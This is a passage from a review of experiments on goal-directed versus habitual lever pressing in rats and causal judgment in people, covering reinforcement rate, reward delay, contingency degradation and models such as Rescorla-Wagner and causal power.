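Holland offered a simpler explanation for the effect of different foods. A rat that earns only one food needs to remember only that pressing brings something good. A rat that earns grain from one lever and sugar from the other has to tell the foods apart to choose between them, so it continues to remember what each lever's food tastes like. Illness after a meal mainly changes how the rat reacts to the taste, so it should reduce pressing only in rats whose memory of the outcome includes that taste.

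If this is right, some rats that fail the devaluation test have no stimulus-response habit. They still press because they expect a reward, but their expectation is too vague for the aversion to affect it.

Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment rules out the version of this idea in which experience with different foods is enough to keep pressing sensitive to devaluation, because their single-lever rats also ate both foods in every session. But nothing these rats did determined which food they got, so they had no reason to distinguish the two. The version in which having a choice makes the difference between the foods important explains the 2010 results as well as rate-correlation theory does, and it also explains Holland's results. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need rats that earn different foods but never choose between them, or rats that switch levers so rarely that a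 short memory cannot cover both levers.

### One lever at a time

Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*. They inserted one lever at a time, with a minute between levers. This is a multiple schedule, in which two schedules alternate and a signal shows which one is active. Here the signals were the lever itself and the chamber light. The rats could choose whether to press but not which food to work for.

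Each of the three experiments used 24 male rats and 15 training sessions. In the first two, the levers delivered different foods, and one group worked on rich schedules (a variable interval of 15 seconds) while the other worked on lean ones (building up to 90 seconds). In the first experiment, both groups had five minutes per turn, so the rich group earned about three times as many rewards. In the second, the rich group had much shorter turns, so the lean group earned more. In the third, every rat had one rich and one lean lever, and both delivered the same pellets.

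| Food on the two levers | Average interval | Length of each turn | Rewards per lever | Pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 700 | No reliable change |
| Different | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | 235 | Lower |
| Different | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 235 | Lower |
| Different | 90 seconds | 24 minutes | 700 | Lower |
| Same | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 235 | Lower |
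| Same | 90 seconds | 24 minutes | 700 | Lower |

In the first experiment, devaluation had a significant effect in the lean group (p < 0.01) but not in the rich group (p = 0.64). The evidence that the groups differed is weaker than these results suggest, because the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.09). In the second experiment, devaluation reduced pressing overall (p = 0.004), with no reliable difference between the groups.

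These results show that rats can stay goal-directed without a free choice. The lean groups never had both levers available at once, even though one group earned 700 rewards on each lever. They also didn't need to compare the foods to choose between levers, which counts against the idea that choosing keeps the taste in memory. A defender of that idea could reply that rats may use the taste to keep track of which lever is which.

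The 24-minute turns pose a problem for rate-correlation theory. The model's memory covers 400 seconds, so for the last 17 minutes of each turn it would contain only steady pressing of one lever. The correlation should be as low as in single-lever training. Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a larger memory that can combine separate episodes in the same surroundings. Colwill and Rescorla's early experiments pose the same problem more strongly, because their rats learned the two actions in separate sessions.

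The five-minute turns create a different problem for the theory. Each turn fills 15 samples, so a memory of 20 always includes at least five without that lever. If the rat counts those samples, presses steadily during the lever's turn and receives pellets at random times, a memory with five such samples gives a correlation of about 0.50 on the rich schedule and 0.23 on the lean one. The theory then predicts more goal-directed control in the rich group, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. If the rat ignores the time without the lever, neither group has much variation to learn from, and the theory cannot explain why the lean group stayed sensitive.

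Habits seem to have needed both many rewards and a high rate of reward, since neither 700 rewards on the lean schedule nor 235 on the rich one removed the effect of devaluation. But the length of the turns also changed between experiments, so the number of rewards may not be the only cause. An older study, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, likewise found that experience with the food could matter more than practice. Letting rats eat pellets while they are not hungry normally changes how much they later work for them, but this treatment lost its effect after long training. The researchers traced the loss to the rats' greater experience of eating pellets while hungry, not to their longer experience of earning them.

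The third experiment conflicts with Holland's result. Both levers earned the same pellets, yet rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less on each lever than rats without one (p < 0.001 for both). Holland's levers had identical schedules, and Hu and colleagues suggest that different schedules make the two actions easier to distinguish. This might allow rate-correlation theory to explain the result on the rich lever, because pellets arrived up to six times as fast there as on the lean lever. But the same reasoning makes the result on the lean lever harder to explain, because pressing it coincided with fewer pellets.

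However, the third experiment is a weaker test of goal-directed action than the other two. The rats ate only one kind of food in the chamber, so an aversion to it could have reduced pressing by making the whole chamber less attractive.

In the third experiment, the aversion reduced pressing more on the rich lever than on the lean one, compared with rats without an aversion. But the rats with the aversion also kept up more of their normal pressing on the rich lever (p = 0.02), even though they had stopped eating the pellets. To explain these seemingly contradictory results, Hu and colleagues propose that frequent reward strengthens both goal-directed control and habit. This is possible if the two strengths add together, as in Perez and Dickinson's model, but they describe the proposal as speculative.

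### A separate signal for each lever

Turner and Balleine (2023) succeeded in producing habits in rats with two levers available at once. In the first experiment of *Stimulus control of habits*, 20 rats saw and heard one of two signals for two minutes at a time, either a steady light with background noise or a flashing light with clicks. Only one lever delivered food during each signal, and it was a different lever for each. Both levers delivered the same sugar pellets, on random-interval schedules of 15 and later 30 seconds.

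After only six sessions with the signals, Turner and Balleine gave half of the rats an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, these rats pressed as much as the others, and both groups strongly preferred the lever that matched the signal. When pellets became available again, the rats with the aversion pressed less and left more pellets uneaten, so the devaluation had worked.

The preference for the correct lever makes this better evidence of habit than a missing devaluation effect alone. A confused rat would not choose the correct lever for each signal. Both levers and both signals predicted the same pellets, so the rats could not have chosen by expecting a particular food. Turner and Balleine acknowledge one alternative, similar to Holland's explanation. The aversion may have changed the rats' reaction to the taste while they kept pressing for something else about the pellets, such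 as relief from hunger.

In a second experiment with 23 rats, one signal became unreliable for the last three sessions: its lever produced food during only half of the signal's presentations. Devaluation then reduced pressing on that lever during the unreliable signal (p = 0.010) but had no significant effect on pressing during the reliable one. This agrees with Thrailkill and colleagues' results with tones and raises the same problem for rate-correlation theory, although Turner and Balleine report no direct test of the difference between the signals. It also shows that the same two levers and the same food can support both goal-directed and habitual control in one animal.

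The habits in the first experiment could have come from the shared food, the reliable signals or both, because Turner and Balleine trained no comparison group with different foods. One of Colwill and Rescorla's later experiments suggests that the shared food matters. They trained rats with two responses, two foods and two signals, and switching the signal swapped which response earned which food. After they devalued one food, the rats made each response more often during the signal under which it had earned the other food. The rats must have learned which food each response earned under each signal, so separate signals do not always produce habits. However, Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which signals made behaviour insensitive to devaluation even though the rats had learned more than one relation between response and outcome.

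The claim that choice protects against habit is therefore too broad. Its best support comes from rats that move freely between two levers for different foods, with no signal indicating which lever will deliver food. Hu and colleagues' lean schedules preserved goal-directed control without a free choice, and Holland's rats formed habits despite having two responses. The choice rats in the 2010 experiment also had two foods to earn, unlike the single-lever rats, so the experiment cannot show that choosing itself protected them.

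## Delay between action and outcome

On all the schedules described so far, a successful press brings food at once. An experimenter can also let every press earn a pellet but deliver it some seconds later. The rat still gets as much food per press as it would without the delay, and it can still earn more by pressing faster, but the pellet no longer arrives close to the press that earned it. Experimenters can therefore use delay to test how much goal-directed control depends on contiguity.

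### Slower learning in rats

In *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992) trained hungry rats on a schedule in which the first press in each second produced food after a fixed delay. The rats learned to press with delays of up to 32 seconds. With a delay of 64 seconds, they pressed no more than yoked rats, whose food did not depend on their pressing.

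A rat can keep pressing while it waits, so the gap between its last press and the pellet is often shorter than the programmed delay. If it presses at random ten times a minute and each press earns a pellet 20 seconds later, that gap is only about 6 seconds on average. The last press did not earn the pellet, but a process that strengthens whatever the rat did just before eating would still strengthen pressing.

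In Critchfield and Lattal (1993), rats received food 30 seconds after a response only if they did not respond again in the meantime, so no response could come less than 30 seconds before food. The response was unusual: breaking a light beam near the ceiling at the back of the chamber. The rats had no previous training, but their response rates still rose from near zero, which shows that rats can learn across a 30-second delay.

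Delay also affects rats that already know the task. In *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, the delay grew by half a second after every four rewards. At 2 seconds, rats pressed less than half as often as rats with no delay, and their rate eventually fell to about a fifth. When the researchers shortened the delay to a second or less the next day, nearly all the rats quickly started pressing again. So a rat that presses less under delay has not necessarily forgotten what the lever does.

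### Causal ratings in people

Delay also weakens people's belief that their actions have an effect. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, Shanks and Dickinson (1991) summarise an experiment they had published with Susan Pearson in 1989. People could tell a key that worked from one that did nothing when the outcome came immediately or after 2 seconds, but not when it took 4 seconds or more.

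People also press less when outcomes are delayed, which gives them fewer chances to see an action and its outcome together. To control for this, Shanks and his colleagues ended each condition after 25 responses instead of after a fixed time, and delay still lowered the ratings (Shanks, 1989, *Selectional processes in causality judgment*).

The 1991 experiment compared what people believed with what they did. Each press of the space bar had a 75% chance of lighting up a triangle on a screen after 0, 2 or 4 seconds. Twelve people rated how far their presses caused the flashes, and another 12 tried to earn points. As a control, the computer replayed the same pattern of flashes after each condition, regardless of what the person pressed.

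Ratings fell as the delay grew, but at every delay they stayed above the ratings for the replayed flashes. The people earning points pressed more than in the control condition only when there was no delay. Pressing less earned them fewer points, because a flash added three points and a press subtracted one. Each press therefore gained 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 points on average, however long the flash took to arrive.

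Shanks and Dickinson attribute the mistake to people's beliefs. With these payoffs, pressing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a flash by more than a third, so someone who believes the effect is weaker has good reason to stop. Shanks and Dickinson acknowledge that a match between ratings and pressing is only a correlation. But delay misled both groups about a key that worked equally well throughout, and a shared belief would explain why they made the same error.

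### Delay and devaluation

Slower pressing and lower ratings do not show whether the remaining behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. In *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) tested this in rats by devaluing the food. In their first experiment, they trained each rat in two contexts. Every press earned food, which came immediately in one context and 20 seconds later in the other.

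After six days of training, devaluation reduced lever pressing when the food had come immediately but not when it had been delayed. Neither long practice nor an interval schedule can explain this insensitivity, because the rats had neither. It is more notable because the researchers devalued the food by letting the rats eat before the test, a method that tends to favour goal-directed control.

In the second experiment, Urcelay and Jonkman placed rats in the chamber, with no lever or food, immediately before each training session. This exposure kept the rats goal-directed despite the 20-second delay.

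### Outcomes that fall in later samples

Rate-correlation theory offers one explanation. Pérez and Dickinson's model counts presses and pellets in 20-second samples, so a late pellet may fall in a different sample from its press. Pérez and Dickinson point out that with a 16-second delay, only presses in the first 4 seconds of a sample bring food within that sample, and with delays of 32 or 64 seconds, none do. Their simulations reproduce the decline in pressing that the 1992 experiments found as the delay grew from 16 to 64 seconds. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* likewise argues that contiguity matters because it strengthens the rate correlation.

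If a rat presses at random and every press earns a pellet, the correlation has a simple form. For a delay of d seconds and samples of L seconds,

r = 1 − d/L

as long as the delay is shorter than the sample. For longer delays, the correlation is zero.

| Delay | 20-second samples | 60-second samples | 120-second samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 seconds | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
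| 16 seconds | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 20 seconds | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 32 seconds | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 64 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

With 20-second samples, the model fits Urcelay and Jonkman's first experiment because a 20-second delay removes the correlation altogether. Perez and Dickinson chose 20 seconds mainly to keep the whole memory to a few minutes. Sample length has little effect on the difference between ratio and interval schedules, but it greatly changes the predicted effect of delay. Samples of 25 seconds would give a correlation of 0.20 at a 20-second delay. This is close to the 0.22 for a random ratio 20 schedule with immediate food, on which animals are usually goal-directed.

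Short samples make it hard to explain why rats learn at longer delays. Critchfield and Lattal's rats had to wait 30 seconds without responding before any food came. A 20-second sample that contained food therefore could not include a response before the food, so the correlation should have been zero or negative. The model's habit system can't explain the learning either, because it learns only when food immediately follows a response. Samples of a minute or two would allow this learning, but the model would then also predict that rats with a 20-second delay stay goal-directed.

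Irregular pressing can raise the correlation. A rat that works for several minutes and then rests has both presses and delayed pellets in its busy samples and neither in its idle ones. This could explain why the rats in 1992 learned with a 32-second delay, but it would also make the loss of sensitivity at 20 seconds harder to explain.

### Credit for the surroundings

Another possible explanation is that the rat comes to expect food from being in the chamber, which is present throughout the delay and when the food arrives, and so learns less about the lever. Time in the empty chamber should weaken that expectation, which would explain why it protected Urcelay and Jonkman's rats from the effect of the delay. Dickinson and colleagues had already found in 1992 that rats with a 64-second delay learned to press if they had spent time in the chamber without the lever before each session.

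Rate-correlation theory could also explain this benefit. Time in the empty chamber adds samples with no presses and no food, which raise the correlation at the start of the session. After 400 seconds these samples have dropped out of memory, so the benefit would have to come early in each session.

*Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement* (Dickinson, Watt and Varga, 1996) provided better evidence for the role of the chamber. All three experiments used a 32-second delay. In the first, time in the chamber without the lever again helped rats learn, but free food during that time reduced the benefit. Both explanations predict this, because free food makes the chamber a better predictor of food and weakens the correlation between presses and food.

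In the second experiment, a brief sound signalled the free food, and the rats learned lever pressing better. A theory based only on counts of presses and pellets cannot explain the improvement, because the sound did not change how much free food the rats received. However, if the rats associated the free food with the sound, they would have associated it less with the chamber, which could explain the improvement. A third experiment, in which each rat was trained on different levers in two contexts with free food in only one of them, supported this explanation.

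Evidence from brain damage also fits this account. According to *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, delay slowed learning less in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a region that helps animals represent their surroundings. With no delay, these rats pressed less than controls, but with a 20-second delay they pressed more. The damage may have weakened the rats' representation of the chamber, leaving the lever with less competition. But it also made their choices more impulsive, so its effects were not limited to learning about the chamber.

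The 1992 and 1996 findings show that the chamber can interfere with learning to press for delayed food, but none of them concerns devaluation. Only Urcelay and Jonkman's second experiment connects time in the chamber with sensitivity to the food's value.

### Signals during the delay

A signal between the press and the outcome changes what the subject perceives without changing the timing of either event. Shanks gave 16 students a task in which a 2-second pause followed each press. The pause lowered their causal ratings, but a tone that lasted for the whole pause raised them again. The students pressed about as often with the tone as without it, and the contingency was the same, so counts of presses and outcomes cannot explain the higher ratings.

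A tone that fills the gap may work by becoming a kind of outcome itself, since it immediately follows the press and leads directly to the flash. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022) used a signal too short to fill the gap. Students pressed the space bar to fire at invading alien mushrooms, and each successful shot produced an explosion after 2 or 6 seconds. In some conditions, the sky turned grey for half a second during the delay. The two experiments had 81 participants each, and the second used only the 6-second delay and varied when the signal came.

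| Experiment | Delay | Signal | Average presses | Causal rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | None | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds after the press | 33.0 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 6 seconds | None | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds after the press | 32.2 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 6 seconds | None | 31.1 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 6 seconds | Immediately after the press | 37.1 | 48.1 |
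| 2 | 6 seconds | Just before the explosion | 29.6 | 36.7 |

With the 2-second delay, the signal reduced pressing (p = 0.015) but left ratings unchanged. With the 6-second delay, it increased both pressing (p = 0.031) and ratings (p < 0.001). In the second experiment, the signal helped when it came immediately after the press, but not reliably when it came just before the explosion. In a third experiment, with 82 students and a 2-second delay, a bright white signal reduced pressing more than the grey one did.

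The sample in which an explosion falls does not easily explain the benefit at 6 seconds, because the signal did not change when any explosion occurred. Competition from the surroundings also seems incomplete as an explanation. On that account, a signal just before the explosion should reduce the credit given to the background, as the sound did for the rats' free food. It could also reduce the credit given to the press, which might cancel the benefit, but this still doesn't explain why a signal immediately after the press helped so much.

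A simpler possibility is that the signal helps people connect an explosion with the right press. Someone who presses several times in 6 seconds can lose track of which press caused the explosion. Critchfield and Lattal's results with rats are consistent with this, since a tone immediately after the response made learning easier, although the rats could learn without it. Alcalá and colleagues propose instead that people treat the press and the signal as one event when the delay is long, whereas the two compete when it is short. They note that temporal-difference models, which update predictions from moment to moment, can explain why competition weakens at longer delays but cannot easily explain why the signal helps.

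Some features of the game limit these conclusions. According to the instructions, a flash in the sky might come from the player's own weapon or a comrade's, so the signal was ambiguous. In half of the conditions, only about two-thirds of presses worked, and the signal followed only those, so players could tell from it that a shot had succeeded. Expectations may also matter. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, examined the role of prior knowledge, and Alcalá and colleagues cite later work by the same pair in which expectations about timing reduced the effect of delay. Players who are used to computers responding at once may discount a late explosion simply because they expect an immediate one.

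### Weaker knowledge or a stronger habit

A devaluation effect can disappear without the habit getting stronger, although Urcelay and Jonkman's title says that delay helps habits form. Suppose that a rat trained with immediate food presses 20 times a minute before devaluation and 10 times afterwards, while a rat trained with delayed food presses 6 times a minute both before and after. Devaluation doesn't change the second rat's pressing, but that rat still makes fewer presses that don't depend on the food's value (6 a minute rather than 10). Delay would have weakened both habitual and goal-directed control, but goal-directed control more. To show that delay strengthens habit, an experimenter would need to find that rats press more for the devalued food after delayed training than after immediate training.

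Most of the evidence is consistent with delay weakening learning in general. Delay slows learning in rats and lowers people's causal ratings, and Pérez and Dickinson's model gives no reason to expect habit to contribute more when food rarely follows a press immediately.

Alcalá and colleagues measured what people believed about an action and how often they performed it, but did not devalue an outcome. Repeating Urcelay and Jonkman's procedure with a brief tone after each press would test the explanations more directly. If rats with a 20-second delay then pressed less after the food was devalued, the tone would have restored goal-directed control without shortening the delay.

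## Contingency degradation and its explanations

In contingency degradation, pellets still immediately follow a rat's lever presses, but added free pellets mean the rat no longer has to press to get food. This differs from delaying the pellets, which makes the rat wait for food but still requires it to press. Degradation usually reduces pressing. One explanation is that the rat comes to expect food from the chamber and so attributes less of it to the lever. Another is that the rat learns how much pressing affects the delivery of food, and now finds that it makes no difference. These explanations share many predictions because their simplest mathematical forms give the same value.

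### A separate chance of reward in every second

On many schedules, including interval schedules, how fast the rat presses affects the contingency. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, avoided this problem by setting the probability of reward second by second. The program delivered a reward with one fixed probability if the rat pressed during a given second, and with another if it did not. The contingency therefore stayed the same however fast the rat pressed.

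Hammond trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. All began with a high positive contingency, meaning that water was much more likely in a second with a press than in one without. He then moved them to a smaller positive contingency, a zero contingency, or a negative one, under which pressing made water less likely. The rats pressed less as the contingency fell.

The zero condition is the most informative because it raised only the chance of water without a press. A press was as likely to bring water as before, so extinction cannot explain the decline. Contiguity cannot explain it either, since the rats had the same opportunity to experience water straight after a press.

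But free rewards also increase the total number of rewards a rat receives. Suppose a rat presses in a quarter of all seconds and each of those seconds has a 5% chance of reward. It earns 0.75 rewards a minute. If every second without a press also has a 5% chance of reward, the rat receives three rewards a minute, four times as many. It will be less hungry or thirsty, and it will spend more of the session eating or drinking. Either change could reduce pressing even if the rat had learned nothing about the contingency.

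Habit learning could also reduce pressing. If reward strengthens whatever the animal has just been doing, free rewards will strengthen activities such as waiting at the spout or exploring a corner, which leave less time for pressing. A rat that has not learned what its presses produce might therefore still press less when rewards come free.

### Earned and free food of different kinds

In 1998, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson dealt with these problems by using two foods. Halbout, Hutson and colleagues (2023) describe a version of the procedure in detail in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*. Their rats first learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sweetened condensed milk, in separate sessions, on schedules that built up to a random ratio of 20.

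Ten days of degradation followed, with one 20-minute session on each lever every day. The first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing that lever's usual food. Each second without a press had the same chance of ending with free food, which was always pellets for half of the rats and always milk for the other half, whichever lever was in the chamber.

The table gives the expected deliveries for a rat that receives free pellets and presses in a quarter of all seconds.

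| Lever in the chamber | Earned food | Free food | Effect of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet lever | 15 pellets | 45 pellets | None |
| Milk lever | 15 portions of milk | 45 pellets | Replaces a chance of a pellet with a chance of milk |

The rat gets 60 deliveries in either session, however much it presses. General hunger, time spent eating and any strengthening of rival activities by the free pellets should therefore affect pressing on both levers about equally. If the rat cuts back more on the pellet lever, it must have learned which food each lever produces.

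In each of three experiments, Crimmins, Burton and colleagues (2022) found that giving rats free food reduced the response that earned the same food more than the response that earned a different one (*Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association*).

The one remaining difference between the foods is quantity. In the example, the rat receives 105 pellets a day but 15 portions of milk, so it may simply tire of pellets. Halbout and colleagues measured the rats' choices in five-minute tests with both levers present and no food, after the sixth and tenth days of degradation. This prevents a rat from filling up on pellets during the test, but a longer-lasting boredom with pellets could still affect its choice.

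### How the chamber takes over the prediction

The explanation in terms of the chamber has a precise form in the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972. The model uses prediction error, but it calculates the error from everything present at the time. Let C be the strength with which the context predicts food and A the strength that pressing adds. In a second with a press, the rat expects C + A. In a second without one, it expects only C. With R equal to 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not, the updates are

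with a press: change in A = change in C = α[R − (C + A)]
without a press: change in C = α(R − C)

Here, p₁ is the probability of the outcome given the action, and p₀ is the probability of the outcome given no action. Learning settles when the upward and downward changes cancel out on average.

1. The action's strength changes only in seconds with a press, where the average reward is p₁. It stops drifting when C + A = p₁.
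2. At that point, the context's changes in seconds with a press also average zero. Its remaining changes come from seconds without a press, where the average reward is p₀, so C = p₀.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves A = p₁ − p₀.

So the action's strength, A, settles at the contingency, although the model never computes a contingency. The derivation assumes that the rat learns at the same rate from food and from its absence. If it learns faster from food, A will usually settle at a different value, but it will still settle at zero whenever p₁ and p₀ are equal.

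In a rat trained with p₁ at 0.05 and no free food, C is 0 and A is 0.05. The experimenter then raises p₀ to 0.05. With α at 0.01, the first free pellet raises C from 0 to 0.01. When the rat next presses, it expects 0.06, but presses still yield only 0.05 on average, so the average error is −0.01 and A begins to fall. The process continues until C reaches 0.05 and A reaches 0. Pressing weakens, even though each press is as likely to produce food as before, because the rat had been expecting more food than it received when it pressed.

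With two foods, the model needs a separate prediction for each. In sessions with free pellets, the context comes to predict pellets, so pressing the pellet lever ends up with a strength of zero. Only pressing the milk lever predicts milk, so that action keeps a strength of 0.05 for milk. It also acquires a strength of −0.05 for pellets, because a press rules out a free pellet in that second. If the rat pooled the two foods, both actions would end at zero and the selective decline would not occur.

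The model also needs a rule for which strength controls behaviour. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, raises this problem for Pavlovian signals, and it applies to actions too. After learning, the total expectation in a second with a press is C + A, which equals p₁ whether or not there is free food. A rat that pressed according to its total expectation would therefore not change its pressing when the contingency was degraded.

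One remedy is to let A alone control behaviour. In choosing whether to press, a rat could use A, the difference between the food it expects if it presses and the food it expects if it doesn't. Some machine-learning algorithms similarly judge an action by subtracting a baseline from its reward. But Gershman describes a 2000 result by Rescorla that casts doubt on whether A really falls to zero. Animals received a signal during which the outcome came no more often than at other times, and they responded about equally to the signal and to the context alone. In a new context, however, they responded more to the signal than to the context, so the signal must have kept some strength that the old context had concealed.

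This suggests that learning about a signal can survive degradation, and that the animal compares the signal with the surroundings when it responds. If actions work the same way, a rat that has stopped pressing in a chamber where it received free food should press again in a chamber where free food has never arrived.

### Learning how far pressing causes food

According to the rival explanation, the rat learns about cause and effect. This explanation requires a measure of how strongly the action causes the outcome, and theorists have proposed several.

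One explanation uses the correlation between press rate and food rate described earlier. Under Hammond's zero contingency, each second is equally likely to bring food with or without a press, so time samples with many presses contain no more food on average than samples with few. The correlation is therefore zero for samples of any length, as long as they cover whole seconds.

Another measure is causal power, which the psychologist Patricia Cheng introduced in 1997. Suppose that pellets have background causes that produce one with probability p₀, and that a press independently produces one with probability w. A pellet arrives if either succeeds, so

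p₁ = p₀ + (1 − p₀)w

which rearranges to

w = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Dividing the difference p₁ − p₀ by 1 − p₀ corrects for occasions when a pellet would have come anyway, which hide any effect of the press. If the probability of a pellet is 0.60 with a press (p₁) and 0.30 without one (p₀), the difference is 0.30 and the causal power is 0.43. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, the difference is the same but the causal power is 0.75. When an action makes the outcome less likely, causal power is the share of outcomes that the action prevents.

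Charles Gallistel and his co-workers measure contingency as information. Gershman describes their approach for Pavlovian signals, where contingency is measured by how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. One way to apply it to pressing is to work backwards from a pellet to whether the rat pressed. A rat that presses in a quarter of all seconds has a 25% chance of having pressed in any randomly chosen second. If pellets come only from presses, every second with a pellet contains a press. A pellet then raises the probability of a press from 25% to 100%, which is two doublings, or 2 bits of information. When free food makes pellets equally likely with or without a press (p₀ = p₁), only a quarter of the pellets come in seconds with a press, so a pellet gives no information about pressing.

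The table applies these measures to the same rat. In every case, a second with a press has a 5% chance of food, and only the chance of free food changes.

| Chance of food in a second without a press | p₁ − p₀ | Causal power | Rate correlation, 20-second samples | Information per pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 2 bits |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.06 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
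| 0.10 | −0.05 | Prevents half | −0.08 | 0.05 bits |

All the measures reach zero together, so the decline in pressing at zero contingency is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Nor is it evidence for causal learning over the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which action strength equals p₁ − p₀ (second column). Gershman interprets this difference causally, as the probability that a signal is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome, provided that the signal never makes the outcome less likely and no hidden factor causes both.

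The measures differ in the last row, where information is positive again because a pellet now makes it less likely that the rat has just pressed, which is also informative. Hammond's rats pressed less under negative contingencies, so an information measure can explain their behaviour only if the animal also tracks whether pressing makes pellets more or less likely. The measures also differ when there is some free food but not enough to remove the contingency. Halving p₁ − p₀ in this way cuts the information per pellet by 96%. An experiment with several intermediate contingencies could use this difference to test the measures against each other, though it would also need a rule for converting each measure into a rate of pressing.

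Causal beliefs are easier to study in people, who can report them. In *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, Biria, Banca and colleagues (2023) gave a degradation task to 30 healthy volunteers and 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Pressing a space bar filled a vase with flowers and had a 60% chance of winning 20 pence. Free rewards then reduced the contingency from 0.60 to 0.30 or to zero. Both groups pressed less, by similar amounts. How much people pressed correlated strongly with how far they judged that their presses caused the rewards.

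This correlation fits the idea that causal beliefs guide pressing but cannot show it, because pressing less might itself change what people believe. Behaviour also does not always match beliefs. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, as its title indicates, reports that people with OCD could know how actions and outcomes were related without their behaviour reflecting that knowledge.

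### Occasions of doing nothing

An experimenter can count presses, but has to choose how long one occasion of not pressing lasts. Nothing in the animal's experience marks where one occasion ends and the next begins. Hammond used one second. *Personality and predisposition to form habit behaviours during instrumental conditioning in horses* describes a version for horses that used three-second blocks, 600 in a half-hour session.

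The calculated contingency depends on how finely the experimenter divides time. Gershman describes Gallistel's argument about a signal that lasts for some time, such as a tone. As the experimenter divides time into shorter slices, the chance of food in any one slice shrinks towards zero both with and without the tone. The difference between the two chances disappears, so a theory based on this difference predicts no conditioned responding.

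Another problem is that a press takes almost no time, so the calculated contingency depends on how finely time is divided. Suppose we divide the rat's experience into tenths of a second, while the schedule still operates once per second with both probabilities at 0.05. A slice with a press has a 5% chance of food, because the pellet follows at once. A second without a press contains ten slices, and the free pellet can arrive in only one of them, so each has about a 0.5% chance of food. The contingency is then 0.045, close to the 0.05 it would be without any free food. As the slices get shorter, the effect of free food on the contingency approaches zero.

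A schedule with zero contingency as the experimenter calculates it therefore has zero contingency for the rat only if the rat compares periods of about a second or more. The rats' decline in pressing suggests that they do. The Rescorla-Wagner derivation depends on the length of a time slice in the same way, so this difficulty favours neither explanation.

Gallistel and John Gibbon avoided dividing time into slices by proposing that animals estimate rates, or outcomes per unit of continuous time. In their theory, an animal responds to a signal when the rate of food during the signal exceeds the background rate by some threshold. Gershman shows that an animal could estimate these rates with an algorithm very close to the Rescorla-Wagner model. The two theories therefore differ much more in how the animal uses the estimates when it responds than in how it learns them.

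His analysis concerns Pavlovian signals such as tones, which have a duration over which to count pellets. A press has no such duration, so applying the analysis to pressing requires specifying how long after a press a pellet still counts as belonging to it. This resembles the problem of sample length in rate-correlation theory.

### Signals for the free food

A signal before each free pellet should separate the two explanations, because it changes what predicts the food without changing how much food arrives or when. Suppose that p₁ and p₀ are both 0.05 and a brief tone sounds before every free pellet and at no other time.

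In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the tone comes to predict the free pellets. No food arrives without a tone or a press, so the context's strength stays near zero. Pressing keeps nearly all of its strength of 0.05, and the rat should go on pressing. Under a simple rate correlation, pressing should instead decline. The correlation is calculated from the numbers of presses and pellets, and the tone changes neither, so it is still zero.

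In the 1996 experiments on delayed food, signalling the free food helped rats learn to press, which supports the context explanation. But those rats were learning a new response, so the result does not show that a signal can prevent the decline of one already learned.

A more careful version of the causal explanation predicts the same benefit. Anyone who wants to know whether a medicine helps them sleep should compare nights with and without it while other influences, such as stress, stay the same. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, describes this as controlling for an alternative cause. Applied to the rat, it means calculating the contingency separately for occasions with and without the tone:

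without the tone: P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The tone accounts for the free food, and the rest is credited entirely to pressing. A causal learner that controls for the tone should also keep pressing.

People can reason in this way. Rottman describes experiments by Barbara Spellman in which participants judged how two liquids affected the flowering of plants. In one experiment, a liquid's overall relation to flowering was the same for every group, but its relation when the other liquid was held constant varied. Participants' judgments followed the second relation. In another experiment, the overall relation varied while the relation with the other liquid held constant stayed the same, and the judgments did not differ.

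This means signalling experiments can do little, in general, to distinguish the two explanations. Rottman cites a proof that the delta rule, the error-correcting rule behind the Rescorla-Wagner model, gradually computes the coefficients of a multiple regression, the standard statistical method for separating the effects of several causes. An animal that follows the rule will therefore behave much like a careful causal reasoner, whether or not it represents causes. Results from signalling experiments do count against theories that use only total presses and total outcomes, including rate-correlation theory in its published form.

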